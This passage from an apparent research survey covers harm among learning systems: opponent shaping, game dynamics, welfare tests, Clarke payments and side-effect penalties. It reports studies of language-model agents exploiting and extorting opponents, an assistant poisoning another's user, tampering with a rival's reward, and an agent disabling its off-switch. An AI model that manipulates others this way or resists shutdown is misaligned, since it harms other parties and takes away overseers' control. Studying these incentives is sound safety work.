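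Foerster and colleagues found a much better outcome in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each, and two LOLA learners averaged −1.04 each. When one of each played together, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner did worse than its opponent but better than it would have against another naive learner.

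Memory likely explains the difference. Players in the repeated game can react to the previous round, and LOLA pairs usually learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on surprising results, the researchers hadn't expected this. The sellers have no such memory, so they can shape a rival only by crowding it out.

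LOLA also assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when both learners use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each learner updates as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) similarly describes LOLA learners as updating as if their opponent will respond, which can move them away from a stable resting point. Both sellers in the last row of the table have made this mistake, since each has expanded to make the other retreat, but neither has retreated.

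### Shaping that exploits and shaping that helps

LOLA requires access to the opponent's parameters and learning rule, and it looks only one step ahead. Model-free methods avoid both limits. They train the shaper on its total reward over many of the opponent's updates, so it learns by trial and error which behaviour steers the opponent well.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tried this with two copies of a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The opponent updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five such games, and it had access to a running count of past moves but not to the opponent's parameters. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

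| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper paid extra for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating often, then cut back in stages while its opponent went on cooperating. The opponent finished with a tenth of what it would have earned from mutual defection. In stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting stag together but hunting hare alone is safer, the same method got both players out of the worse equilibrium. Incentives seem to determine whether shaping harms or helps the opponent, since changing the shaper's own reward was enough to turn exploitation into cooperation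 in the prisoner's dilemma. The games and the model were small, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger systems.

In Chicken, whether the shaper harmed the other player depends heavily on the baseline. Each pair of naive learners settled on one player swerving and the other going straight, so the average of 2.00 combines runs that a given player won with runs that it lost. A player that would have swerved anyway lost nothing to the shaper.

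Exploitation may even be part of how cooperation arises. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation that starts from extortion, in which an agent rewards another just enough to keep it cooperating and takes most of the gains. A learning-aware agent does best against naive learners by extorting them. When two learning-aware agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and both end up cooperating.

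Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, reproduced this sequence without building any model of the opponent's learning into their agents. They first trained an agent against many random fixed strategies until it could work out its opponent's strategy within a game and adapt to it. They then froze that agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort the first. When they trained two extorters against each other, both became more cooperative. The full training scheme, in which agents played half their games against other learners and half against random strategies, also ended in cooperation, but it ended in mutual defection if the researchers removed the random strategies or told the agents whom they were facing. An agent that adapts to its opponent is therefore open to extortion, and in these experiments that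 weakness helped to produce cooperation.

A more direct approach is Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much more it earns an agent than its usual behaviour would. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out the method, agent i replaces its own advantage A_i with

A_i + βγ · Σ_j (agent i's discounted past advantages, added up) · A_j,

where the sum runs over the other agents, β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount factor. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, the formula favours actions that help the others. If it has gone badly, the formula favours actions that hurt them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made several families of language models greedy in social dilemmas, whereas an adapted version of Advantage Alignment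 taught them to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. They held up well even against agents trained to exploit them. Each punishment lowers another system's value, so a definition of harm that looks at one action at a time would count it against the agent, even though the prospect of punishment keeps cooperation going.

Keeping a system's parameters secret probably does little to protect it from shaping. Lee and colleagues used meta-learning to discover an update rule that uses only the agent's own experience, including its opponent's observed moves, and its own payoffs. Across five games, the rule had the best average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, some of which have access to their opponents' policies. The rule cooperates partly because of its training, though, since the researchers credited both copies with their average value when it played against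 itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperation between AI systems, lists opponent shaping as a dual-use capability and warns that influence over others would make a misaligned system much more dangerous.

### Learners that circle or drift

Learning can also go wrong when nobody is steering it. Every system's own gradient can be put into one list. The game's Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each entry in that list changes with each parameter. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) splits J into a symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

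If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. All the learners are then climbing a single shared function, even if none of them knows it, and gradient learning usually settles down. The two-seller market is one. Its Jacobian has rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), and the shared function is

q1 + q2 − q1² − q2² − q1·q2.

This function rises from 0.3125 to 0.3333 as the sellers move from the joint-profit point to the equilibrium, even though both sellers' profits fall.

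If S is zero everywhere, the game is what Balduzzi and colleagues call a Hamiltonian game, and the learners go round in circles. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. One system controls x and has value V_1 = xy, and the other controls y and has value V_2 = −xy, so what one gains the other loses. Their gradients with respect to their own variables are y and −x, so the point (x, y) always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the equilibrium at (0, 0). With infinitely small steps, it circles forever. With steps of size δ, its squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + δ² each round, so with a step size of 0.1 it spirals slowly outward.

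Neither system loses on average over a full circle, because each gains on one stretch what it loses on the next. The experiments by Foerster and colleagues on matching pennies, another zero-sum game, are consistent with this. Pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA learners both averaged a reward of 0, but the naive pairs' rewards varied more because they failed to settle, with a standard deviation of 0.37 compared with 0.02 for the LOLA pairs.

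Most games mix the two kinds of motion. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*, point out that splitting the Jacobian at each point is not the same as splitting the game, and that a game can't in general be written as the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. Splitting the Jacobian is still useful for designing algorithms. Letcher and colleagues use the antisymmetric part to turn each learner's step towards the equilibrium, and Foglia, Colao and Borzì (2026), in *MultiLRSGA*, extend a version that needs less computation to any number of players. Each player's correction depends on its interactions with all the others, so a learner can't calculate it from its own rewards alone.

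Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Markets*, describe a stranger case, which they call "half a game":

V_1 = w1·w2 − (ε/2)·w1² and V_2 = −(ε/2)·w2²,

where system 1 controls w1, system 2 controls w2, and ε is a small positive number. System 2 ignores system 1 and moves steadily to w2 = 0. System 1 then follows it to w1 = 0. In simulations with slightly noisy gradients, both systems settled when they learned at the same rate. When the researchers cut system 2's learning rate to an eighth, system 1 became unstable. It still moved towards zero, but the noise kept knocking it away.

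The instability comes from amplification. For any given w2, system 1's best choice is w1 = w2/ε, so with ε = 0.01, any change in w2 shifts that best choice by a hundred times as much. If a disturbance shifts w2 by a small amount d and the systems learn equally fast, the disturbance fades before system 1 can catch up, and w1 peaks at about 0.37·d/ε. If system 2 learns at an eighth of that speed, the peak is about 0.74·d/ε and w1 takes far longer to return. This calculation keeps d the same at both speeds. If slower learning also made the disturbances smaller, that would counteract the increase in the peak.

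System 1, the fast learner, gains from system 2's slowness. While w2 is away from zero, system 1 earns a reward by following it, and the slowdown gives it more time to do so. Its total reward from one disturbance until both systems settle is about 14 times as large in the slow case. System 2's slowness disrupts system 1's learning without setting back its objective, so instability counts as harm here only if system 1 also has an interest in remaining stable.

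Balduzzi and colleagues propose to fix this by subtracting w1·w2 from V_2, so that system 2 loses whatever system 1 gains from their interaction. This is the smallest example of a smooth market, a design meant to account for externalities. The two systems now circle as they approach zero, and slowing system 2 eightfold makes almost no difference. The symmetric part of the new Jacobian pulls each system back towards zero, which guarantees convergence in continuous time at any pair of learning rates.

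### Changing another system's objective

All these calculations treat V_j as fixed. But some systems learn their objective as well as their policy, which gives others a reason to interfere with that learning. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, considers AI assistants that don't know their reward function and must infer it from the behaviour of the people they serve. One assistant may then gain by changing what another learns.

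In Ward's example, two people want two types of vaccine in different proportions, and each has an assistant that makes vaccines. One assistant can poison the other's user, who then gives no feedback. The second assistant no longer learns what its user wants, and the first has more say over the final mix. Ward defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence another player's action in a way that lowers that player's utility. If the influence leaves the player better off, it is a cooperation incentive.

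As a remedy, Ward suggests having every assistant assume that all people want similar things. The other user's choices are then evidence of what an assistant's own user wants, so the assistant has a reason to observe those choices rather than interfere with them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this works only while the assistant is uncertain, because once it has learned all it can, it no longer needs the information and can start manipulating. Ward accepted the point and was unsure about endorsing the assumption, which may also be false.

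Manipulation of this kind also hides the evidence of harm. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make its target behave in any way, and has no preference about which targets behave in which way, an observer can learn nothing about the target's reward function from its behaviour. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer can't rule it out. Anyone assessing the harm afterwards therefore needs some other record of what the target's objective was.

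In Ward's example, the user's wishes never change, so they provide a fixed standard. The case is harder when the objective itself has changed. Suppose that seller 1 tampers with seller 2's reward function so that it subtracts 0.3 for every unit sold, a cost that nobody pays. Seller 2 learns to cut its output from 1/3 to 0.133, and seller 1 expands to 0.433. Seller 2's real profit falls from 0.111 to 0.058. Under the new reward function, however, seller 2 is better off, because the old outputs would have scored 0.011 and the new ones score 0.018. Seller 2's learning still works throughout, so checking whether it converges would not reveal a problem.

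Judging harm by the new objective would let a manipulator change the objective so that its interference no longer counts as harm. In the extreme case, it could install a constant reward, and no later outcome would count as a setback. The old objective is not always the right standard either. If engineers correct seller 2's reward function because it ignored refunds, the seller will probably score worse on the old function, but few people would call the correction a harm.

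For a system that serves someone, the best standard for judging harm is usually what that person or firm wants from the system. The firm behind seller 2 wants real profit both before and after the tampering, so the tampering is harmful and the refund correction is helpful. This standard depends on the firm's aims staying the same, and it doesn't help when the change is to a person's preferences.

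## Harm measured by who ends up worse off

Economists usually judge a change by comparing what each party had before and after it. For learning systems, this means comparing values and ignoring how the systems arrived at them. The comparison therefore works even for a system that has stopped learning or has no gradient to inspect.

### Pareto-worsening and the per-victim test

A change is a Pareto-worsening if it leaves at least one party worse off and none better off. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available change would help one party without hurting another. Under the stricter per-victim test, a change is harmful if it leaves anyone worse off, even if others gain.

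The two tests give different results for the first move away from the joint-profit point in the two-seller market. When seller 1 alone raises its output from 0.25 to 0.275, it gains 0.0056 and seller 2 loses 0.0063. This is harm under the per-victim test but not a Pareto-worsening, because seller 1 gained. If seller 2 then makes the same move, it gains 0.005 and seller 1 loses 0.0069, so the second move isn't a Pareto-worsening either. But both sellers now earn 0.12375, less than the 0.125 they started with, so the two moves together are a Pareto-worsening.

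In any game, a small enough step along a system's own gradient benefits that system if the others stay still, so the step can't be a Pareto-worsening, even if it harms every other system. When applied to one system at a time, the Pareto test therefore detects only blunders, in which a system hurts others and gains nothing itself.

The test also doesn't account for the size of the loss. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two equilibria. The players get 15 and 10 points in one and 1 and 11 in the other. Moving from the first equilibrium to the second isn't a Pareto-worsening, because one player gains a point even though the other loses 14.

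In a zero-sum game, one player can lose only if another gains, so every joint policy is Pareto-optimal and the test never finds harm. The language-model shaper that took 0.99 points a round from its opponent in matching pennies would pass the test.

The Pareto test's main advantage is that its findings of harm are hard to dispute, because nobody gained from the change or has a reason to defend it. Neither test requires adding one system's rewards to another's. If engineers double seller 2's reward function, both tests give the same answers as before, but any sum of the two sellers' rewards changes.

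### What to compare with

Both tests need a baseline, and the amount of harm depends largely on which baseline is used. Suppose the sellers have reached the Nash equilibrium, where each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. The table shows how much harm seller 1 is doing to seller 2, measured against six baselines.

| Alternative | Seller 2's profit | Harm to seller 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stay at the equilibrium | 1/9 | 0 |
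| Both produce 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/72 |
| Seller 1 produces 1/4, seller 2 still produces 1/3 | 5/36 | 1/36 |
| Seller 1 is absent, seller 2 still produces 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Seller 1 is absent, seller 2 produces its best output, 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/36 |
| Seller 1 produces 2/3, seller 2 still produces 1/3 | 0 | −1/9 |

Seller 1 behaves the same way in every row. In the last row, it could have flooded the market and driven the price to zero, so its restraint counts as a benefit worth 1/9. Few people would accept that baseline, because any system would then get credit for not carrying out a threat.

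The other rows are harder to rank. If the equilibrium is the baseline, ordinary competition is harmless and only more damaging behaviour counts as harm. Using 1/4 for seller 1 assumes it should have held back, which needs a separate argument. In the rows where seller 1 is absent, its mere participation counts as harm. These rows resemble the inaction baselines common in work on side effects. Under the fifth row's baseline, seller 1 costs its rival 5/36 while earning only 4/36.

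It isn't always clear what the equilibrium baseline should be, even though it looks the most neutral. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that in markets where only language-model agents set prices, some set-ups ended with prices near the monopoly level and others at the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A price cut by one such agent is a setback to another if the two would normally have kept prices high, but not if they would normally have competed.

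### Externalities and the price of anarchy

An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others that the party's own objective does not include. Ng and colleagues give pollution, overfishing and traffic as the classic cases. In the market, each extra unit from seller 1 costs seller 2 an amount equal to q2, which is the cross-gradient with its sign reversed.

One remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the party that causes an externality for the damage. A tax of 1/4 on every unit would keep both sellers at the joint-profit point, because it cancels the gradient of 1/4 that pulls them away from it. Each seller would then pay 1/16 in tax and keep 1/16, which is less than the 1/9 it earns at the untaxed equilibrium, unless the tax authority gives the money back. Economists would also hesitate to tax this effect because it works entirely through the price, so buyers save what seller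 2 loses on the units it was already selling.

Setting the right tax requires a central authority that knows the cost of the damage. Ng and colleagues contrast this with an approach based on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. The authority still has to choose a cap on the total damage, but it then issues permits for that damage and lets the parties trade them. If the permits cover the whole cap and trading costs nothing, the outcome is Pareto-optimal no matter who held the permits at first.

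The price of anarchy measures the combined welfare loss from all the ignored effects. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it as the best achievable total welfare divided by the total welfare at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. In the market, welfare means the two sellers' total profit, which is 2/9 at the only equilibrium and 1/4 at the joint-profit maximum, so both ratios are 9/8. Counting buyers' welfare as well would change which output is best.

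Garrido-Merchán's main example is a road network that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. One road always takes an hour, say, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower, and everyone spends an hour. A planner would send half of them down each road, which cuts the average trip to 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, and no network in which delays rise linearly with traffic has a higher price of anarchy. Compared with the planner's split, the selfish outcome is a Pareto-worsening, because half of the drivers lose 30 minutes and nobody gains.

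A toll equal to x would produce the planner's split. But the drivers on the second road would then spend half an hour driving and pay a toll worth another half-hour. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, so no driver is better off until someone spends that money on them.

The price of anarchy is useful for learning systems because some bounds on it don't require the systems to reach an equilibrium. If a game meets a condition called smoothness, the bound also covers the average outcome of no-regret learners. The road network meets this condition, so in the long run a fleet of no-regret routing agents should spend at most a third more time travelling than it would under a planner. Garrido-Merchán adds that a gap of this size comes from letting the agents decide separately, and a better optimizer won't close it.

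*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Agents bid less than a prompt is worth to them to keep some profit, so the best-suited agent sometimes loses. At any equilibrium, the auction achieves at least 63% of the best possible welfare, and at least 86.5% if the agents' values are independent. If a second agent always values the prompt at half the average top value or more, the 63% guarantee rises to about 82%.

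These guarantees concern a total, so they don't show who lost. Trivedi and colleagues also assume that a response is worth exactly what the user pays for it, and leave out externalities, such as a winner slipping an advertisement into its answer. An auction could therefore score close to 100% on this measure even if its winners hurt people outside it.

### Charging each party for the harm it does

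The Clarke payment assigns a share of the cost to each party. It comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a procedure that asks the parties how much they value each possible outcome, picks the outcome with the highest total and charges party i

(the most the others could get in total if i were absent) − (what the others get in total with i present).

Garrido-Merchán works through an auction of two items, A and B. Bidder 1 values A at 6, bidder 2 values B at 5, and bidder 3 values the pair at 9 but wants neither item alone. The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of 11. Without bidder 1, the pair would go to bidder 3 and the others would get a total value of 9. They get only 5 when bidder 1 takes part, so bidder 1 pays the difference, 4. By the same reasoning, bidder 2 pays 9 − 6 = 3, and bidder 3 pays nothing.

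The payment makes truthful reporting each party's best strategy. A party's report affects what it pays only by changing the outcome, and the party is charged exactly what everyone else loses from that change. Each party therefore does best when the total value to all parties is highest, and the mechanism is designed to choose that outcome if the reports are true.

The baseline is that party i is absent and the others have reorganized, as in the fifth row of the table. This baseline can leave parties with no profit. In the two-seller market, the sellers would produce 1/2 in total under the mechanism and earn a total profit of 1/4. Seller 2 could have earned 1/4 alone, so seller 1 pays 1/4 minus whatever seller 2 earns, which is seller 1's entire profit. Seller 2 also pays its entire profit, because seller 1 could have earned 1/4 alone.

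### Clarke payments for learning agents

Ng and colleagues extend the Clarke payment to agents that act repeatedly in an environment. At each step, every agent submits a value for each possible joint action. The mechanism carries out the joint action with the highest total value, and each agent receives its reward minus its Clarke payment. An agent calculates each value by adding up the rewards it expects to follow from the joint action and subtracting the payments it expects to make later.

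In their simplest example, two agents stand at the entrance to a tunnel that leads to a treasure and has room for only one of them. Agent 1 values the treasure at 100 and agent 2 values it at 90. If both report these numbers, agent 1 enters and pays 90, the value agent 2 loses because agent 1 is there. Agent 1's net gain is 10.

The result depends on both agents calculating their gains in the same way. If agent 1 anticipates the payment and reports only its net gain of 10, while agent 2 still reports 90, the mechanism wrongly selects agent 2, which pays 10 and gains 80. If both agents anticipate the payment, they report 10 and 0, and agent 1 enters for free. Agent 1 again gains 10, but the payment no longer reflects any harm to agent 2.

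Ng and colleagues prove two guarantees for their look-ahead values. An agent does best by reporting honestly if all the others do, and no agent expects to end up below zero if all the values are non-negative. Both proofs assume that every agent fully knows the environment and the mechanism. Ng and colleagues call these assumptions extreme, and then survey ways for agents to learn approximate values from experience. The proofs don't cover values learned this way.

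They say the second guarantee means that agents are never worse off for taking part, which is true only if the agents would otherwise get nothing. The two sellers each earned 1/9 at the equilibrium and would get 0 under the mechanism, so both would have reason to object even though the guarantee holds.

The payments also may not equal the total harm. In another of Ng and colleagues' examples, a factory can make two units of a product. Agents 1, 2 and 3 want one unit each and value it at 100, 80 and 60, and agent 3 arrives one step late. Agents 1 and 2 get the units and pay 60 each, because either one's absence would have freed a unit for agent 3. They pay 120 in total, although agent 3 lost only 60. In the auction, the payments totaled 7, which was less than the value of the pair bidder 3 lost, 9.

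The Shapley value is one way to make the shares add up. Garrido-Merchán describes it as averaging a party's effect over every order in which the parties could arrive. If agent 1 joins agent 3 first, there are enough units for both, but if it joins after agent 2, it takes agent 3's unit. Agent 1's average harm to agent 3 is therefore 30. Agent 2's is also 30, so the shares add up to 60.

Ng and colleagues also simulated two oil refineries bidding for pollution permits. With no charge for pollution, the refineries would emit about 303,000 tons of greenhouse gas a day. The simulated authority capped this at 15,000 tons and sold the permits in five batches. The winner of each batch paid the loser's bid, which is the Clarke payment for a single item. Refineries that bid what each batch was worth to them paid about $750 per permit on average.

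Two Q-learners rewarded for their own profits brought the price down to about $100. When both were rewarded for their joint profit, the price fell to zero, although they communicated only through the permits each had won. When each also gained from the other's losses, the price fluctuated around $550. A Clarke payment measures harm from the others' reports, so its accuracy depends on what they have learned to report. It also measured only what one refinery's purchases cost the other. People who breathe the air made no bids, and only the cap protected them.

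### When one party's gain cancels another's loss

A more basic objection to both the price of anarchy and the Clarke payment is that they add everyone's welfare together. In the auction, because bidder 1 takes part, bidder 3 loses a pair of items worth 9 and bidder 2 gains an item worth 5. Bidder 1's Clarke payment is the difference, 4. But bidder 3 would have no reason to care that part of its loss was bidder 2's gain.

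A higher total leaves enough to compensate the losers, which is the usual reply, but the mechanism doesn't require the winners to do so. Bidders 1 and 2 get 11 between them, so they could pay bidder 3 the full 9 and still have 2 left. Instead, they pay 7 to the auctioneer. Passing that 7 on to bidder 3 would fall 2 short of full compensation. It would also give bidder 3 a reason to lie, since claiming that the pair was worth 10 would raise both payments by 1.

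Adding values also requires a common unit. Firms can use money, but two reward functions written by different engineers have no natural exchange rate, and a system whose rewards happen to be large will dominate the total. Ng and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that charging for social cost won't restrain a single superintelligent agent if its welfare outweighs everyone else's.

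Other ways of combining values give less weight to gains by the better-off. Stastny and colleagues compare the sum of the values with the lowest value and the product. All three measures favour the outcome that pays 15 and 10 over the one that pays 1 and 11. But in a milder game, the sum favours one equilibrium, the lowest value favours the other, and the product favours tossing a coin. They argue that systems trained separately on different measures may fail to cooperate at all, even when every measure is reasonable.

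The per-victim test avoids this cancelling, but it would forbid too much if used as a rule for behaviour. If seller 2 enters a market where seller 1 was a monopolist, seller 1's profit drops from 1/4 to 1/9. A rule against any loss would keep every newcomer out. The practical compromise is to guarantee all parties a minimum and allow losses that leave them above it.

### Guaranteeing a fallback

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) sets each agent's minimum at what it could get by refusing to cooperate. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the combined plan, and decides whether to commit to it. If they all commit, the environment makes them carry out the plan; otherwise, every agent acts independently. During training, a penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than independent play would.

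In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, for a combined score of −2 per round, while independent learners defected and scored −4. The trained agents also accepted plans in which they would defect and the other would cooperate, so each agent must rely on its own veto to avoid being exploited. In a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 or 10 agents, they agreed to more than 99% of the joint plans, and most of them learned to contribute.

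Harm can also depend on how many steps a plan covers. Zhu and colleagues tested a game in which one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, and independent play earns both of them 0. Each agent can veto a plan, and the one who would lose vetoes any single-step plan. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, so each gained 1 over every two steps. A per-victim test applied to each step separately would find harm every time, even though both agents chose the arrangement.

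Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, combine a minimum with a sum by having the group look for the highest weighted total payoff among the outcomes that keep every agent above its own threshold. The agents begin by acting at random, and after each round every agent broadcasts a single bit. An agent at or below its threshold always sends 0, and any other agent sends 1 with a probability that rises with its payoff. Rounds in which everyone sends 1 are therefore most common for the outcome with the highest total, and they never occur when an agent is at or below its threshold. Each agent finally settles on the action it took most often in those rounds.

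With enough exploration, this method very probably finds the best permitted outcome, but only if there is exactly one. The two-seller market has many, because however the sellers split a total output of 1/2, their total profit is the same. The thresholds also do not protect anyone during the random phase.

When agents can pay one another, their total payoff can be maximized without leaving anyone worse off. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes payments that sum to zero across the agents and leave each with at least its payoff at a baseline equilibrium. The designer chooses how to divide the surplus. In the market, the surplus over the Nash equilibrium is 1/4 − 2/9 = 1/36, so equal shares would give each seller 1/9 + 1/72 = 1/8. Under Clarke payments, the sellers earned the same total profit but kept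 none of it.

Some changes to the rules need no payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player better off with certainty, given some assumptions about how they behave. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. If both sellers promised not to produce more than 1/4, each would do best by producing 1/4, whatever the other did, and would earn 1/8 instead of 1/9. Either seller could detect a broken promise from the price.

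All of these methods depend on the fallback, which another system may be able to lower in advance. A LOLA seller facing a naive rival pushes the rival's profit down to 0.0625. If the two then negotiate with 0.0625 as the rival's fallback, an agreement that pays the rival 0.07 leaves it above that fallback, although it would have earned 1/9 (about 0.111) against another naive seller. A fixed minimum of 1/9 would prevent this, but someone would have to set it before the sellers started learning.

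## Harm as a loss of what others can achieve

One family of definitions measures harm by what a party could still achieve rather than by what it is getting now. These definitions come mostly from research on side effects, where usually only one system is learning.

### Side effects of a single learner

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who foresaw this could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Because such damage tends to be bad whatever the task, Amodei and colleagues suggest looking for a general penalty that would work across many tasks.

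"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treats side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, and notes that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Ideally, a system would understand the interests of everyone around it and avoid harming them, but the paper describes practical systems as a long way from this. A penalty on side effects doesn't need a model of anyone's interests. Other people and systems can count as part of the environment, so researchers can study the problem with a single learner.

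Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such penalties into two design choices. At each step, the system receives

r − β · d(x, b)

where r is the reward for the task, x is the present state of the environment, b is a baseline state, d measures how far x deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a system will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns more than the penalty costs, but it will walk around a vase.

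An obvious choice for d is the difficulty of getting back from x to b. But once the baseline is out of reach, this penalty is already at its maximum, so a system that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(x, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states and R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from x. If the best route from x to s takes N steps, the reachability is γ^N, where γ is a discount factor. If N is random, the reachability is the average of γ^N. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the system cannot reach has a reachability of 0.

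Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else that can change, and γ is 1, so distance doesn't matter. The room has four possible states, and the system can reach all of them while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the system a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real one. For auxiliary reward i, Q_i(s, a) is the most that the system could earn in the long run after taking action a in state s, which is its attainable utility for that goal. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

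Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The system then learns from the reward

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), with Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

Because the penalty is divided by the scale, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten changes nothing. The weight λ sets how cautious the system is. In the experiments, the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. Finishing would have ended the episode and reduced every attainable utility to zero, making the penalty equal to the scale and the agent's net reward 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

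The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe anything that people want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their small grid environments. They take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, breaking a machine makes every goal that depends on it harder to achieve.

A third measure starts from the assumption that someone may want the system to do another task in the same place afterwards. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the system an extra reward of

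β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and V_i(s) is the best discounted reward the system could get on that task if it started from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise. A system that breaks a vase gives up its reward for every future task that involves the vase.

### Obstruction and the choice of baseline

Amodei and colleagues warned that penalising all change since the start gives a system a reason to resist change from any source, including other agents' actions. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who will eat it irreversibly if it arrives. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, even though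 leaving it alone would have been just as quick.

The basic future-task reward has the same flaw. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that a system has an interference incentive if, with no task to do, it could earn more of the extra reward by departing from its default policy. Their smallest example has two states. The default policy permanently moves the environment from the first state to the second, but the system can also keep it in the first, where both states remain available as future goals. The system has an interference incentive whenever F(first) > (1 − γ) · F(second), where F is the probability that a state will be the future goal. With γ = 0.99 and equal probabilities, the condition becomes 0.5 > 0.005, which holds by a wide margin.

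The standard reply is to compare the present state with the inaction baseline b, the state the environment would be in if the system had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so taking it away no longer reduces the penalty. The future-task reward can use the same baseline by giving the system no credit beyond what it could have earned from b. If the environment is deterministic, V_i(s) becomes the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(b), and Krakovna and colleagues prove that the interference incentive disappears. In the restaurant, the baseline cut interference from once per episode to never. When a neural network estimated the values, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

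The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose a robot's task is to save a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase is whole. Once the robot has collected its reward, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot is then penalized once for saving the vase and gains nothing by breaking it again.

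But a comparison over one step can miss delayed effects. Suppose a system will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so AUP's penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. Simulating several more steps of inaction after each option fixes this, because it shows that the system shuts down if it waits and stays on if it disables the switch.

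Turner and colleagues tested versions of AUP with these simulations on five small problems. To pass, an agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, avoid bumping into a person, leave its off-switch working, save a vase without then putting it back in danger, and let a pallet continue toward a person.

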